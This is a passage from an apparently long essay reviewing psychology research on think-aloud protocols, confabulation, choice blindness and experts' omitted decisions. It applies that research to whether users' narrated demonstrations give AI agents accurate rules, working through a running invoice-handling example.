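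An unpublished study by Baranowski, which Ericsson and Simon review, comes closer to her work because it involved skilled people making judgments. Clinical psychologists judged two series of profiles. During the second series, some of them talked while an experimenter asked for more explanation where it seemed necessary. Simple formulas described the psychologists' judgments about equally well whether or not they talked. But for those who had to explain their judgments, the formulas carried over less well from one series to the other. Explaining had apparently changed how much weight they gave each piece of information. They also took two or three times as long.

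### Preferences that are hard to put into words

The extra thought that goes into an explanation usually helps people in tasks with a right answer, but it may harm judgments that depend on something they can't easily describe.

The best-known example is verbal overshadowing, which Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported in 1990. Participants watched a video of a bank robbery. Some then described the robber in writing, while others did an unrelated writing task. Those who described him were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a lineup.

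Later studies found smaller effects, and in 2014 a large group of laboratories repeated the experiment with methods they had fixed in advance. The difference was 4 points when participants wrote the description right after the video and 16 points when they wrote it 20 minutes later. The effect therefore seems real, but it depends heavily on timing.

*Towards a procedure for eliciting verbal expression of non‐verbal experience without reactivity* (Ericsson, 2002) discusses verbal overshadowing within Ericsson and Simon's theory. Asking someone to describe a face in detail goes well beyond plain thinking aloud, so the finding doesn't contradict the near-zero average for the plain method. The finding also concerns memory for faces, while invoices are mostly text and numbers.

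Experiments on preferences are more relevant to intent. In *Thinking too much* (Wilson and Schooler, 1991), 49 students rated strawberry jams, and those who first analyzed why they felt as they did agreed less with expert ratings than the others. In a second study of 243 students choosing college courses, those who analyzed their reasons also made choices that agreed less with expert opinion.

Agreement with experts is a questionable standard for judging students' jam preferences. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) used a better one, people's satisfaction with their own choices. Students who thought about their reasons before choosing a poster to take home chose a different type of poster from the other students, and three weeks later they were less satisfied with it. People who look for reasons seem to concentrate on features that are easy to put into words, and sometimes choose by those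 features instead of the ones they care about.

According to Wilson and colleagues, this is most likely when people know little about the subject, when their feelings and beliefs conflict, or when a reason against their initial attitude comes to mind. They accept that the new attitude may sometimes be better informed. A bookkeeper with years of experience should therefore be less vulnerable than a student choosing a poster. But it is still easier for her to say "large" than to say what makes her uneasy about a supplier. A new employee recording a task for the first time may not have a settled preference at all.

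### A report can be true and still leave things out

If the bookkeeper says "supplier name, then the total" and also glances at the date, her remark is true but incomplete. Ericsson and Simon argue that such a gap is no reason to discard the rest of a report.

Their strongest evidence that what people say is true comes from card-sorting experiments in which people stated a rule and then placed a card. Across 34,408 trials, Dulany and O'Connell found only 11 in which people put the card somewhere other than where they had said it would go. In another experiment, the reasons people gave for their placements fitted the placements in all but 2 of 1,962 trials.

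These numbers are impressive, but they show only that people's words match their actions. The bookkeeper's explanation would pass the same test even if newness governed her choice, because all three of the invoices she held were large. The card experiments are more convincing where people announced a rule in advance and then followed it. A reason that someone gives after a choice is much weaker evidence, since many reasons will fit that choice.

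Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people may have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices. Ericsson and Simon replied that, in the experiments behind this argument, researchers had mostly asked people about things they had never paid attention to, or had asked too late or too generally. Their defense of verbal reports therefore covers thoughts that people report as they have them, and gives much less support to explanations.

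Ericsson and Simon are less optimistic that verbal reports are complete. Some information never enters working memory, some enters it but the person doesn't mention it, and some is forgotten by the time anyone asks. People also tend to fall silent when a task gets hard. This is a problem for a recorded skill, because the bookkeeper may talk freely through twenty routine invoices and go quiet over the one that requires judgment.

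### Speaking during the task or afterwards

Concurrent reports, given during a task, come mainly from working memory, while retrospective reports, given afterwards, rely more on long-term memory. Ericsson and Simon think retrospective reports can still be informative if the task is short and the researcher immediately asks about that particular attempt.

General questions such as "How did you do these tasks?" are riskier because people may generalize from one or two attempts they remember, or describe how someone ought to do such tasks. The bookkeeper could recite her firm's payment policy without remembering anything about the invoices she has just handled.

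Leading questions cause a similar problem. If a researcher asks whether someone used a particular subgoal, the person can say yes without consulting their memory. An unprompted mention of the subgoal is much stronger evidence. Likewise, asking the bookkeeper "Did you hold this because it was large?" would be less informative than asking an open question.

Russo and colleagues compared concurrent and retrospective reports. In one condition, students solved a problem in silence and then recalled their thoughts with only their answer in front of them. For Raven's matrices, they averaged 4.6 statements per problem, compared with 17.7 when they thought aloud during the task. For addition, they averaged 7.6, compared with 10.1. They had evidently forgotten a lot, especially the early steps.

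When students described their work afterwards with the addition problem in view again, they made an average of 13.3 statements, compared with 10.1 while solving it. Russo and colleagues suspect that the students were partly reconstructing the calculation. Some of the additional steps may have been real ones that the students had no time to mention while adding, but without a perfect record of their thoughts, nobody can tell how many were invented.

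Asking people to explain their work only after they finish can still affect how they do it. Accuracy also changed in some of the retrospective conditions, even though the students worked in silence, perhaps because they knew they would have to report their thoughts. The same could happen with OpenAI's Record & Replay, where a user who expects to write down decision points afterwards may start looking for them during the task.

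### Thinking aloud on a larger scale

Traditional think-aloud studies often had only a few participants because someone had to transcribe and code every recording by hand. Language models now do most of that work. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recruited 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Another 60 people played without being asked to talk.

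Software transcribed the recordings, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then converted each transcript into a graph of the player's search. Each point in the graph was a set of available numbers, and each connection was an operation or subgoal that the player mentioned. Claude agreed with two human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other, but it coded all 4,947 usable attempts in under two hours for $74. The human coders took more than eight hours on average to code 50 attempts.

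People who thought aloud solved 49 percent of the problems, and those who didn't solved 53 percent of the same problems, a difference that could be due to chance. Thinking aloud increased the average time from 117.7 to 125.1 seconds. The same problems were hard for both groups, which supports the view that plain thinking aloud mainly slows people down.

The gaps in the speech were larger. Wurgaft and colleagues excluded 1,240 of the 6,400 recorded attempts, nearly a fifth, because the transcripts contained nothing relevant to the game, even though software checked every 20 seconds whether participants were talking enough. A user who narrates an office task alone, without such reminders, could easily leave longer gaps.

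The study found connections between speech and success, but it didn't test how well speech predicts what people do next. Players solved 65 percent of problems when they mentioned one subgoal, such as trying to make 12, and 53 percent when they mentioned none. On problems that required division, 47 percent of the people who failed never mentioned dividing. They probably hadn't considered it, although some may have thought of it without saying so.

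Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026), in *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, collected speech from people playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of games that is more like computer work. The games come without instructions, so players have to discover both the rules and the goal. The dataset contains 144 completed games by 64 people, with 136,876 actions aligned with the players' speech. A player who keeps pushing an object might be experimenting, carrying out a plan or acting on a mistaken belief, and the speech can help distinguish these.

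Liu and colleagues listed the rules of each game by hand. They then had GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, read the transcripts alongside the actions and mark when each player first understood each rule. In a check of 100 of these annotations, 97 were correct. The model found evidence of understanding for 78.1 percent of the main rules that players had a chance to see. For the rest, there was not enough evidence in the transcripts and actions, although every player in the dataset had won.

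That figure also overstates how much the speech revealed, because the model could count purposeful actions as evidence of understanding. Like the Game of 24 study, this one did not test whether the speech predicted later actions. It had no silent comparison group and included only completed games.

In half of the games, players described at least one rule without giving all its details. One player said that an enemy followed their path but didn't mention the delay in its movement. A rough description was enough for a player who could watch the enemy and adjust. Similarly, "large" may be enough for the bookkeeper, who can look at each invoice and decide, but an agent has only the word to work from.

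*Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct test of whether think-aloud transcripts help predict people's choices. In its data, 72 people explained their reasoning before each of 19 choices between risky options. A language model wrote small programs to predict each person's choices, using either their behavior alone or both their behavior and their think-aloud transcripts. The researchers scored the programs on choices the language model had not used to write them.

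The rules in a recorded skill have to pass a similar test. The programs based on transcripts fitted better for 43 of the 72 participants (59.7 percent), and the average improvement was statistically reliable (p = 0.001), so speech contains useful information about future choices. But adding the transcripts didn't improve the result for the other 29. Since everyone in the data talked before choosing, the comparison can't show whether they would have made the same choices in silence.

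### Asking the bookkeeper for her reasons

In its tip about narration, Anthropic asks users for reasons, which Ericsson and Simon class as Level 3 verbalization. The reassuring results for plain thinking aloud don't apply to giving reasons, and experiments that tested it often found that it changed how people did the task.

Ericsson and Simon observe that people who just think aloud generally don't state their motives or reasons. If the company asked only for plain thinking aloud, it would get a more natural demonstration but less of the information it wants from the narration.

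Having to explain herself may make the bookkeeper more careful, and she might prefer a skill based on that work. But if speaking changes what she does, her actions can no longer serve as an independent check on her words. Suppose she normally holds invoices because the supplier is new. After saying "I skip these because they are large", she starts following that explanation and pays a 900-dollar invoice from a new supplier, which she would otherwise have held.

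The earlier calculation shows how this could mislead a learner. With a reliability of 0.8, her remark gives the size rule a probability of 0.80. If talking has no effect on her actions and she slips 5 percent of the time, as before, seeing her pay the 900-dollar invoice raises the probability to 0.99.

If someone who normally follows the newness rule would pay the invoice half the time after such a remark, the payment raises the probability of the size rule only to 0.88. If the remark makes her follow the size rule as closely as someone who always uses it, the payment is no evidence at all, and the probability stays at 0.80. A learner that ignores the remark's effect on her actions would be 99 percent sure of the wrong rule, because it would count the payment as independent support for the remark.

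## Experiments on whether people know why they chose

Even if talking didn't change how the bookkeeper worked, her explanation could be false. She might hold an invoice because she doesn't recognize the supplier, but believe she held it because of the amount. Psychologists call this confabulation, a sincere but false account of one's own reasons.

Confabulation is hard to detect because a researcher first has to know the real reason for someone's choice. Researchers therefore usually introduce an influence themselves by changing one detail for some participants. They check whether those participants' choices shift, then ask them why they chose as they did.

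### Stockings and detergent

Nisbett and Wilson ran several small experiments of this type for their 1977 paper. In one, presented as a consumer survey, they asked 52 passersby which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when the interviewers asked about it, nearly everyone denied that it had mattered.

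In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words and later answered questions such as "name a detergent". Students who had learned the pair "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide". Across eight pairs like this, the share of expected answers rose from 10 to 20 percent. Most students still remembered the pairs, but they almost never gave them as a reason. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, that their mother used it, or that they liked the box.

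These numbers don't show that any particular student was wrong. If 10 percent of students say "Tide" without the word pair and 20 percent say it with the pair, about half of those who say it with the pair would have said it anyway. A student who mentioned his mother's detergent may have been right. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their planted causes may have been necessary but not sufficient, so people could be right to name something else as more important.

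People also made the opposite mistake and credited things that had no effect. The researchers gave 152 students an excerpt from a John Updike novel in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Omitting it made no detectable difference to the story's emotional impact, but 86 percent of the students who read the description said it had increased the impact. The bookkeeper's remark could be this kind of mistake, since "large" is a believable reason for holding an invoice even if size didn't influence her.

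Nisbett and Wilson say they chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their experiments don't measure how often people misreport their reasons. They also say their own predictions about what would influence people were no better than the participants' reports.

### What an outsider would have guessed

Nisbett and Wilson think people explain their choices by judging which causes are plausible. Someone who says she enjoyed a party because she liked the guests may just be applying the general idea that people enjoy parties when they like the guests. If so, an outsider who knows only the basic facts should give much the same explanation.

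Nisbett and Bellows tested this with women who read the file of an applicant for a job at a crisis center. They varied five facts, including whether the applicant had excellent academic credentials and whether she had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers rated her on four qualities and then estimated how much each fact had influenced each rating. Separate observers, who never saw the file, predicted how such facts would influence them. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none.

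| Quality | Readers' reports and the real effects | Readers' reports and observers' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy for clients | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| How much they liked her | −0.31 | 0.89 |

The readers were accurate only about intelligence, where the observers did just as well (0.98). Presumably everybody knows that academic credentials are supposed to indicate intelligence. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of self-knowledge only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

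That is also a good standard for narration. Claude watches a recording like an observer with a great deal of general knowledge, so a user's explanation helps only if it tells Claude something it would not have guessed.

The experiment is weaker evidence than it appears from the table. Each correlation compares group averages for only five facts, so the averages could hide a few readers with excellent insight. Readers who saw the file with the spilled coffee never saw the file without it, so they couldn't observe what difference it made. In 1978, Smith and Miller reanalyzed the data and found clear evidence that the readers did have some access to their reasons. They also objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined which mental processes people supposedly can't report. They suggested that researchers study when people have access to their reasons instead of arguing about whether they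 have any.

Ericsson and Simon replied that researchers had asked people about causes they never attended to. This explains the stockings result well, and probably the word pairs too, since few students would have been thinking about the ocean when they named a detergent. But it is a better defense of psychology's methods than of recorded skills. If the bookkeeper reacts to unfamiliar names without attending to them, we can't blame her for not mentioning them, but the skill will still lack that reaction.

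Newell and Shanks went further in a 2014 critical review, arguing that many apparent cases of unconscious influence come from poor tests of awareness. A good test should be reliable, focus on what actually drove the choice, come soon after the choice, and be sensitive enough to detect whatever the person knows.

The stocking experiment arguably fails the second of these requirements. Suppose a shopper examines the pairs from left to right and switches to the next pair whenever it seems at least as good as the last. If the stockings are identical, she ends up with the rightmost pair. But she compared quality at every step, so "quality" is a reasonable answer, and position mattered only because it set the order in which she looked. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) likewise argues that skeptical readings of the experiment are wrong about what introspection should be able to reveal.

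### Explanations after split-brain surgery

Michael Gazzaniga's work with split-brain patients produced striking cases of confabulation. Surgeons had cut the main bundle of nerve fibers between the two halves of these patients' brains to treat severe epilepsy. The left half usually controls speech and the right hand, and it receives input from the right side of the visual field. The right half controls the left hand and receives input from the left side of the visual field.

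In the best-known test, the left half of a patient's brain saw a chicken's claw and the right half saw a snowy scene. When he had to pick related pictures, he pointed to a chicken with his right hand and a shovel with his left. The researchers asked why, and he said that the claw went with the chicken, and that you need a shovel to clean out the chicken shed. The half of his brain that was talking had not seen the snowy scene. Vogel (2024), in *The neurocognitive basis of confabulatory introspection*, describes such patients as spontaneously making up stories to explain decisions that were based on information the speaking half lacks.

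There is little doubt about the real cause here, or that the patient couldn't report it. He gave a sensible explanation that fitted everything he could see, when he could have said he didn't know. This shows that people can explain a choice fluently without access to the reason for it. It doesn't show how often people with intact brains do so, because their brains don't physically cut the information off from speech.

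### Choice blindness

In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to study false explanations in healthy people one choice at a time. They showed 120 participants pairs of photographs of women and asked which face was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the picture they had chosen and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, he used a card trick to hand them the other picture instead.

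Participants noticed only 13 percent of the switches at the time. The figure was no more than 26 percent even when the researchers counted everything people said afterwards. Participants noticed somewhat more switches when they had unlimited time to choose, but not when the faces were less similar. Of those who noticed nothing, 84 percent said they would have noticed if someone had switched the pictures.

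Participants also gave reasons for choices they hadn't made. Some were certainly false, as when a participant who had chosen a blond woman said he liked her dark hair. Others were evidently true of the original choice, as when a participant praised the smile of a woman who looked solemn in the picture now on the table. Many kinds of answer, such as that she had a nice face, could have applied to either woman.

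Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real choices and explanations of switched ones. In a related experiment, *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson et al., 2006) compared the wording statistically and found very few differences. So when a model interprets a narrated demonstration, an explanation's confidence or detail is little reason to trust it.

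A person holding a photograph who has to explain why he chose it will naturally look at it and describe something attractive. That makes his answer unreliable after a switch, but he may still know why he made his other choices. Johansson and colleagues raise the possibility that confabulation is normal and that true explanations are what need proving, but their results don't require that conclusion.

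People use whatever is in front of them, but this is a problem for narration because the bookkeeper explains her decision while looking at an invoice that shows the amount but not her firm's history with the supplier.

### Whether people really miss the switch

Choice blindness occurs with food and drink as well as faces. Hall et al. (2010), in *Magic at the Marketplace*, let shoppers choose between two jams or two teas, then secretly gave them the one they had rejected and asked them to explain their choice. The shoppers noticed no more than a third of the switches, and no more than half even when the tastes were as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit.

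In *A gap in Nisbett and Wilson's findings*, Petitmengin, Remillieux and colleagues (2013) repeated the face experiment with 30 students and added an interview. For one of the three switched pictures, the interviewer first placed the picture face down and spent 17 to 45 minutes helping the student relive the choice. The interviewer asked *how* the student had chosen, never *why*, with questions such as what happened when the student first saw the faces, what the student looked at next, and what happened just before pointing. Whenever the student drifted into general explanations, the interviewer returned to that particular choice.

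Students noticed 20 of 25 switches after an interview, compared with 16 of 48 without one. The rate without an interview is similar to the original result when participants had unlimited time to choose, so the study also replicated that result fairly well. The interviewed students gave much fuller accounts of how they had compared the faces, averaging 2,900 words instead of 208.

The result suggests that people remember more about a choice than they report when quickly asked why they made it. But the interviewer knew which pictures had been switched and may have given hints, although Petitmengin and colleagues checked that the interviewers had not suggested anything about the faces. The students also had to recall the chosen face repeatedly before seeing the wrong one. They only needed to remember the face to notice the switch, so their reasons for choosing it could still have been wrong.

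A more basic objection is that people may notice a switch and say nothing. In 2025, Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues tested this in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, using a computer instead of a card trick. In their first experiment, 41 people chose the more beautiful of two color photographs, and on eight of 30 trials the computer then showed them the one they had not chosen. They mentioned 56 percent of the switches at the time. When the researchers revealed the manipulation, participants correctly identified 83 percent of the switches they had not mentioned.

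Ten people had mentioned none of the eight switches, but afterwards they picked out an average of 6.7 of them. Nine said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment, and eight admitted giving reasons for choosing them anyway. Participants' pupils also widened more after a switch, even when they didn't mention it.

The second experiment used black-and-white faces, as in the original study, and gave less clear results. The 23 participants did not report 26 percent of the switches, either at the time or afterwards. Their pupils widened on these trials too, but pupils may react before a person is aware that anything is wrong.

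| Experiment | Switches noticed or mentioned at once | Including later reports |
|---|---|---|
| Johansson and colleagues, faces on cards | 13% | At most 26% |
| Petitmengin and colleagues, no interview | 10% | 33% |
| Petitmengin and colleagues, after interview | 32% | 80% |
| Grassi and colleagues, color photographs | 56% | 92% |
| Grassi and colleagues, faces on screen | 60% | 72% |

The share of switches that people miss depends on the experiment's design. Reluctance to speak up can't explain all the misses, because Vogel found that people still miss switches when told to look for them. The original figure of 13 percent probably understates how often people notice, but the basic effect seems to be real.

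The speaker's sincerity matters less to someone building a skill. A participant who knew the picture was wrong and explained it anyway wasn't confabulating, but a learner would still have received a false reason. A user could similarly approve a drafted skill that contains a rule she never meant.

### Reporting the weight of each attribute

None of the experiments so far quite tests whether people can say how much each factor counts in their decisions, which we need to know to build a skill. A person handling invoices, for example, weighs several factors at once, such as the amount, the supplier and the due date.

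Psychologists began studying this with a method called policy capturing. They give an expert many cases described by the same few facts, and use statistics to find the weights that best reproduce the expert's judgments. They compare these weights with those the expert claims to use. In 1971, Slovic and Lichtenstein reviewed such studies, mostly of clinical psychologists diagnosing patients from test scores and stockbrokers judging shares. They concluded that the experts had poor insight into their own judgments, and that every study that allowed a comparison showed serious discrepancies between stated and calculated weights.

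Nisbett and Wilson were surprised that nearly all the studies of experts found at least some agreement between reported and actual weights, since they had hardly seen such agreement anywhere else. They suspected that the clinicians and brokers were remembering rules from their training, and could have given the same weights before seeing a single case. They proposed testing whether an expert's report of his own weights is closer to his actual weights than his estimate of an average colleague's weights is.

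Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, carried out a much stronger test. They recruited 300 Americans for each of three studies. In two of these, people made 100 choices between pairs of imaginary rental homes, and in the third they chose between real movies, knowing that they would have to watch a trailer for one of their choices. A table described each option by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and traffic. The standard model of such choices adds these up:

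value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Each *x* is the option's score on one attribute, and each *w* is the weight the person gives that attribute. Suppose a buyer gives size a weight of 0.75, kitchen quality 0.20, and everything else zero. A home that scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen is worth 0.715 to her. A home that scores 0.5 for size and 1.0 for its kitchen is worth 0.575, so she chooses the bigger home.

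People often use shortcuts instead. In these studies, only 40 percent of people used the full formula. Others may consider only one attribute, give equal weight to all the attributes they care about, or choose the option that is better on more attributes, ignoring by how much. With equal weights, the same person would choose the home with the better kitchen, because its scores add up to 1.5 instead of 1.1. Earlier researchers assumed that everyone used the full formula, so they could mistake an accurate report of a shortcut for poor self-knowledge.

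Morris and colleagues worked out each person's weights and method from their choices and compared them with what the person reported afterwards.

| Measure | Homes, study 1 | Homes, study 2 | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between stated and calculated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, leaving out people who used only one attribute | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| The same, counting only each person's three most important attributes | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.42 |
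| Share of people who described their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

These are high correlations, especially for homes. When the researchers described the home studies to 147 decision scientists, the average prediction was 0.44, and only three predicted 0.80 or higher. Many specialists evidently greatly underestimated how much people know about their own choices.

The studies also compared these self-reports with outsiders' estimates, as Nisbett and Wilson had called for. New participants looked at someone else's choices and tried to work out that person's weights and method, with a bonus for accuracy. Their estimates of the weights had an average correlation of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for movies, well below the 0.80 and 0.57 for people reporting on themselves. The people who made the choices therefore knew something that the choices alone did not reveal, although they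 may have been partly remembering their past preferences instead of observing their own thinking.

This is the best evidence so far in favor of narration. The observers were in a similar position to a model that learns from silent recordings. They had 100 varied choices to study but still missed a good deal that the people choosing could have told them. The difference was larger for movies, perhaps because an outsider finds it harder to guess what someone likes in a movie than in a home.

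People were less reliable when they described how they combined the attributes. Those who used a particular shortcut were about twice as likely to report it as those who didn't. If a learner starts out 50 percent sure that someone uses a shortcut, such a report should raise the probability to only about 67 percent. The correlation of 0.80 for the weights also can't simply be used as the reliability *r* of the bookkeeper's remark, because it measures agreement across nine attributes rather than the chance that the one reason she names is the right one.

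Accuracy also varied from person to person, from nearly perfect to worse than chance. Morris and colleagues tested traits that might explain this, including reasoning ability, experience with similar choices and how introspective people considered themselves, but none reliably predicted accuracy. A company therefore can't identify trustworthy narrators by asking users how well they know themselves.

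A student thesis by Farber (2026) suggests the opposite. 471 people each made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, then ranked the attributes. The attribute they ranked first was the one that best explained their choices in only 12.9 percent of cases, compared with about 11 percent expected from guessing. But 27 choices may be too few to identify the most important of nine attributes. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed that accurate results required that many. Some of the mismatches in the thesis may therefore come from measurement error rather than poor self-knowledge.

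### When stated reasons are likely to be right

Nisbett and Wilson expected people's reports to be accurate when the real cause is easy to notice and believable, and when there are few other believable causes that had no effect. Morris and colleagues' results fit this quite well. Their participants saw all nine attributes in a table and had to wait seven seconds before each choice. The researchers had told them to pay attention to how they were choosing. People who relied on a single attribute could usually name it.

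The three invoices are a harder case. Size and newness are both believable reasons for holding an invoice, so the bookkeeper could easily name the wrong one. Newness is also less noticeable, because it is the absence of earlier invoices from the supplier. Nisbett and Wilson predicted that people would seldom mention the absence of something as a cause, even when it had influenced them.

She does have the advantage of speaking immediately. Nisbett and Wilson thought delay was perhaps the greatest threat to accuracy, because people forget what influenced them and fall back on stereotyped explanations. Still, Morris and colleagues' participants did well after 100 choices, so delay may do less harm when someone applies the same preferences to every choice. Delay should matter more for an unusual invoice she handled differently from the rest.

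Professional training could also help people explain their choices accurately. Nisbett and Wilson expected university admissions officers and car mechanics to be fairly accurate about their judgments, because others have taught them which factors should count and correct them when they go wrong. Much office work is similar. But a user who recites what she learned in training will be least accurate when she departs from it. Her explanation may be most valuable in those cases, because a language model could probably have guessed the standard rules without her help.

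### Laboratory choices and office work

In some ways, the experiments make people look worse than they would at work. At work, nobody secretly swaps the bookkeeper's invoices after she has dealt with them. Many of the hidden influences are also ones that users would not want in a skill. A shopper would much rather have an agent look for the best-quality stockings than choose the pair on the right. Office work has similar influences, such as the order in which invoices arrive, and it does no harm if the narrator leaves them out.

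Unfamiliar suppliers are different, because a firm may have good reason to check them. When users don't mention something that influenced their choice, the omission matters if that influence is part of what they want.

Morris and colleagues' studies may overstate how well people would know the reasons for their choices at work. The researchers varied the attributes across 100 choices, while size and newness always go together in the bookkeeper's recording. Real work also rarely presents attributes in a neat table, and Morris and colleagues acknowledge that people may have less insight when the attributes are less explicit.

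Their model also assumed that each attribute adds to or subtracts from an option's value independently of the others. A bookkeeper who holds an invoice only if it is both large and from a new supplier doesn't fit this model. The studies therefore don't measure how well people report conditions that work only in combination, which are common in office rules.

The form of the questions may matter even more. Participants in these studies went through a list of all nine attributes and rated how much they had cared about each. They also described their choices in their own words, but the published accuracy figures come only from the guided questions. A user talking to Claude has no such list. The bookkeeper said "large" and went on to the next invoice, but she might have rated the supplier's history highly if someone had given her a form that listed it.

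## What experts leave out when they explain their work

The bookkeeper mentions only what occurs to her as she works, and the more experienced she is, the less occurs to her. Suppose she does hold large invoices, but also holds any invoice whose bank details have changed since last month. Checking the account number takes her half a second, and she has done it so many thousands of times that she doesn't mention it.

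In that case, her remark about size is true but incomplete. An omission, unlike a misreport, puts nothing false in the skill file, but an agent that follows every instruction it has can still send money to a fraudster's account.

### How practice makes steps hard to report

A new bookkeeper has to remember to check the bank details, then find the account number on the invoice, look up the one on file, and compare the two. Each step passes through her working memory, so she could report it.

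John Anderson, a psychologist who built computer models of skill learning, described two changes that come with practice. Steps that always follow one another merge into one, and facts that the learner used to retrieve from memory become part of the step. Someone who has processed enough invoices sees an unfamiliar account number and puts the invoice straight into the Hold folder, without recalling an instruction to do so. According to Ericsson and Simon's theory, she has no instruction to report, even if she tries to explain everything.

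The philosopher Michael Polanyi used the term tacit knowledge for what people know but can't put into words. Some of it was once in words, like the check on the bank details, which she could probably recall if reminded. Other tacit knowledge, such as how to recognize a face or balance a bicycle, was never in words.

Experts also divide up a task differently from beginners. In 1981, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser asked eight doctoral students in physics and eight undergraduates to sort 24 textbook problems into groups. The undergraduates tended to group problems by the objects in them, such as springs or inclined planes. The doctoral students grouped problems by the law used to solve them, such as conservation of energy, even if one involved a spring and another an inclined plane.

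When a physicist says "this is an energy problem", another physicist knows what to do next, but a beginner doesn't know how to recognize an energy problem, and the physicist hasn't explained it. Similarly, someone who says "this invoice looks wrong" hasn't explained how they can tell.

To study what skilled people remember of their own actions, Beilock and Carr (2001) had college golfers and novices putt on an indoor green and then write two descriptions, one of how to putt in general and one of the putt they had just taken. The golfers wrote more than the novices about putting in general, but less about their last putt. Beilock and Carr called this expertise-induced amnesia.

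This is a problem for narration, because an expert explaining what she just did has a much richer general account of the job to draw on. She may fill gaps in her explanation with how the job is supposed to go. If she did something else this time, she misreports what she did instead of just leaving it out.

### Where the 70 percent figure comes from

People who design training often say that experts leave out about 70 percent of their decisions when they explain a task. Yates, Feldon and Clark make this general claim in *Using cognitive task analysis to capture expert knowledge and skills*, where they describe a course on cognitive task analysis. Cognitive task analysis is a family of structured interview and observation methods for drawing out how experts make decisions.

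The clearest evidence for the figure comes from two small studies of surgeons. In *The Use of Cognitive Task Analysis to Improve Instructional Descriptions of Procedures* (2012), Clark, Pugh and colleagues interviewed ten trauma surgeons about inserting a femoral artery shunt, a temporary tube that keeps blood flowing through an injured artery in the thigh. Four described the procedure from memory, and five did so with visual aids and surgical instruments in front of them. The researchers picked one surgeon at random for a cognitive task analysis, and an eleventh surgeon approved the resulting description.

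The unaided group, apparently the four without instruments, left out nearly 70 percent of the necessary decision steps. Having the instruments at hand made descriptions more complete.

The same paper also reports that the description from the cognitive task analysis was about 70 percent more complete and accurate than the others. This figure is easy to confuse with the first 70 percent. If that description contained 17 of 20 steps and the others contained 10, for example, it would be 70 percent more complete, but the others would have left out only half of the steps.

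The standard of comparison is also a problem, because the complete list seems to have come from the one surgeon who had the special interview. If so, his description was bound to score well, and any surgeon who does the operation a little differently would appear to have forgotten something.

*The use of cognitive task analysis to reveal the instructional limitations* (2014), from the same research group, uses a better standard and gives separate rates for actions and decisions. The researchers filmed three experts teaching a cricothyrotomy, an emergency operation that opens an airway through the front of the neck. They later interviewed those three and three more surgeons about the procedure and drew up a list of 46 steps. They then checked the transcripts of the teaching sessions against the list.

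| Kind of step | Number on the list | Average number left out while teaching |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical knowledge | 14 | 10 (71%) |
| Actions | 27 | 14 (51%) |
| Decisions | 5 | 3.6 (73%) |

The surgeons also explained how to do an action, as opposed to just what to do, for only 3.6 of the 27 actions.

The figure of 70 percent is about right for decisions, but the surgeons left out 60 percent of the 46 steps overall. People who cite the research sometimes overlook this distinction. For example, *Identifying the Cognitive Demands on Experts' Decision Making in Liver Transplantation* (Morozova, Martindale and Currie, 2017) cites Clark and colleagues as finding that experts left out almost 70 percent of the information that novices need.

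The omission rate for decisions also depends on very few observations. Three surgeons each had five decisions to mention, and together they left out about 11 of the 15. If they had mentioned one more, the rate would have been 67 percent, and if they had mentioned one fewer, 80 percent. The two studies' decision rates seem to come from a total of seven surgeons describing two emergency procedures. The rates are good evidence that experts leave out many of their decisions, but we shouldn't expect the same percentage in other occupations, such as bookkeeping.

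For recorded skills, the difference between actions and decisions matters more than the exact rates. The researchers worked from transcripts, so they counted a step as left out if a surgeon showed it with his hands but didn't mention it. A screen recording would capture many such actions but much less about decisions, because it shows only which option the user took. The options an expert rejects are especially likely to be missing. *Expertise in Cognitive Task Analysis Interviews* (Koh, Koedinger and colleagues, 2015) notes that experts examine only the best options and leave out the others without realizing it.

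Interviews recover some, but not all, of the missing material. In the 2014 study, the surgeons described an average of 44 percent of the 46 steps before a trained interviewer prompted them and 66 percent afterwards.

These rates don't include misreports, such as a surgeon describing a step wrongly. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, observe that experts' unaided explanations contain significant inaccuracies as well as omissions. They also point out that earlier studies comparing lessons based on more and less complete accounts changed the lessons' design along with their content, which weakens the evidence that more complete accounts make for better teaching.

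### What silence tells a learner

With an omission rate, we can work out how much a learner should conclude from silence. Suppose there is an even chance that the bookkeeper has a second condition for holding invoices, and that if she has one, she fails to mention it 73 percent of the time. If she has no second condition, she certainly won't mention one. After a recording in which she mentions none, the probability that she has one is:

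0.5 × 0.73 / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.42

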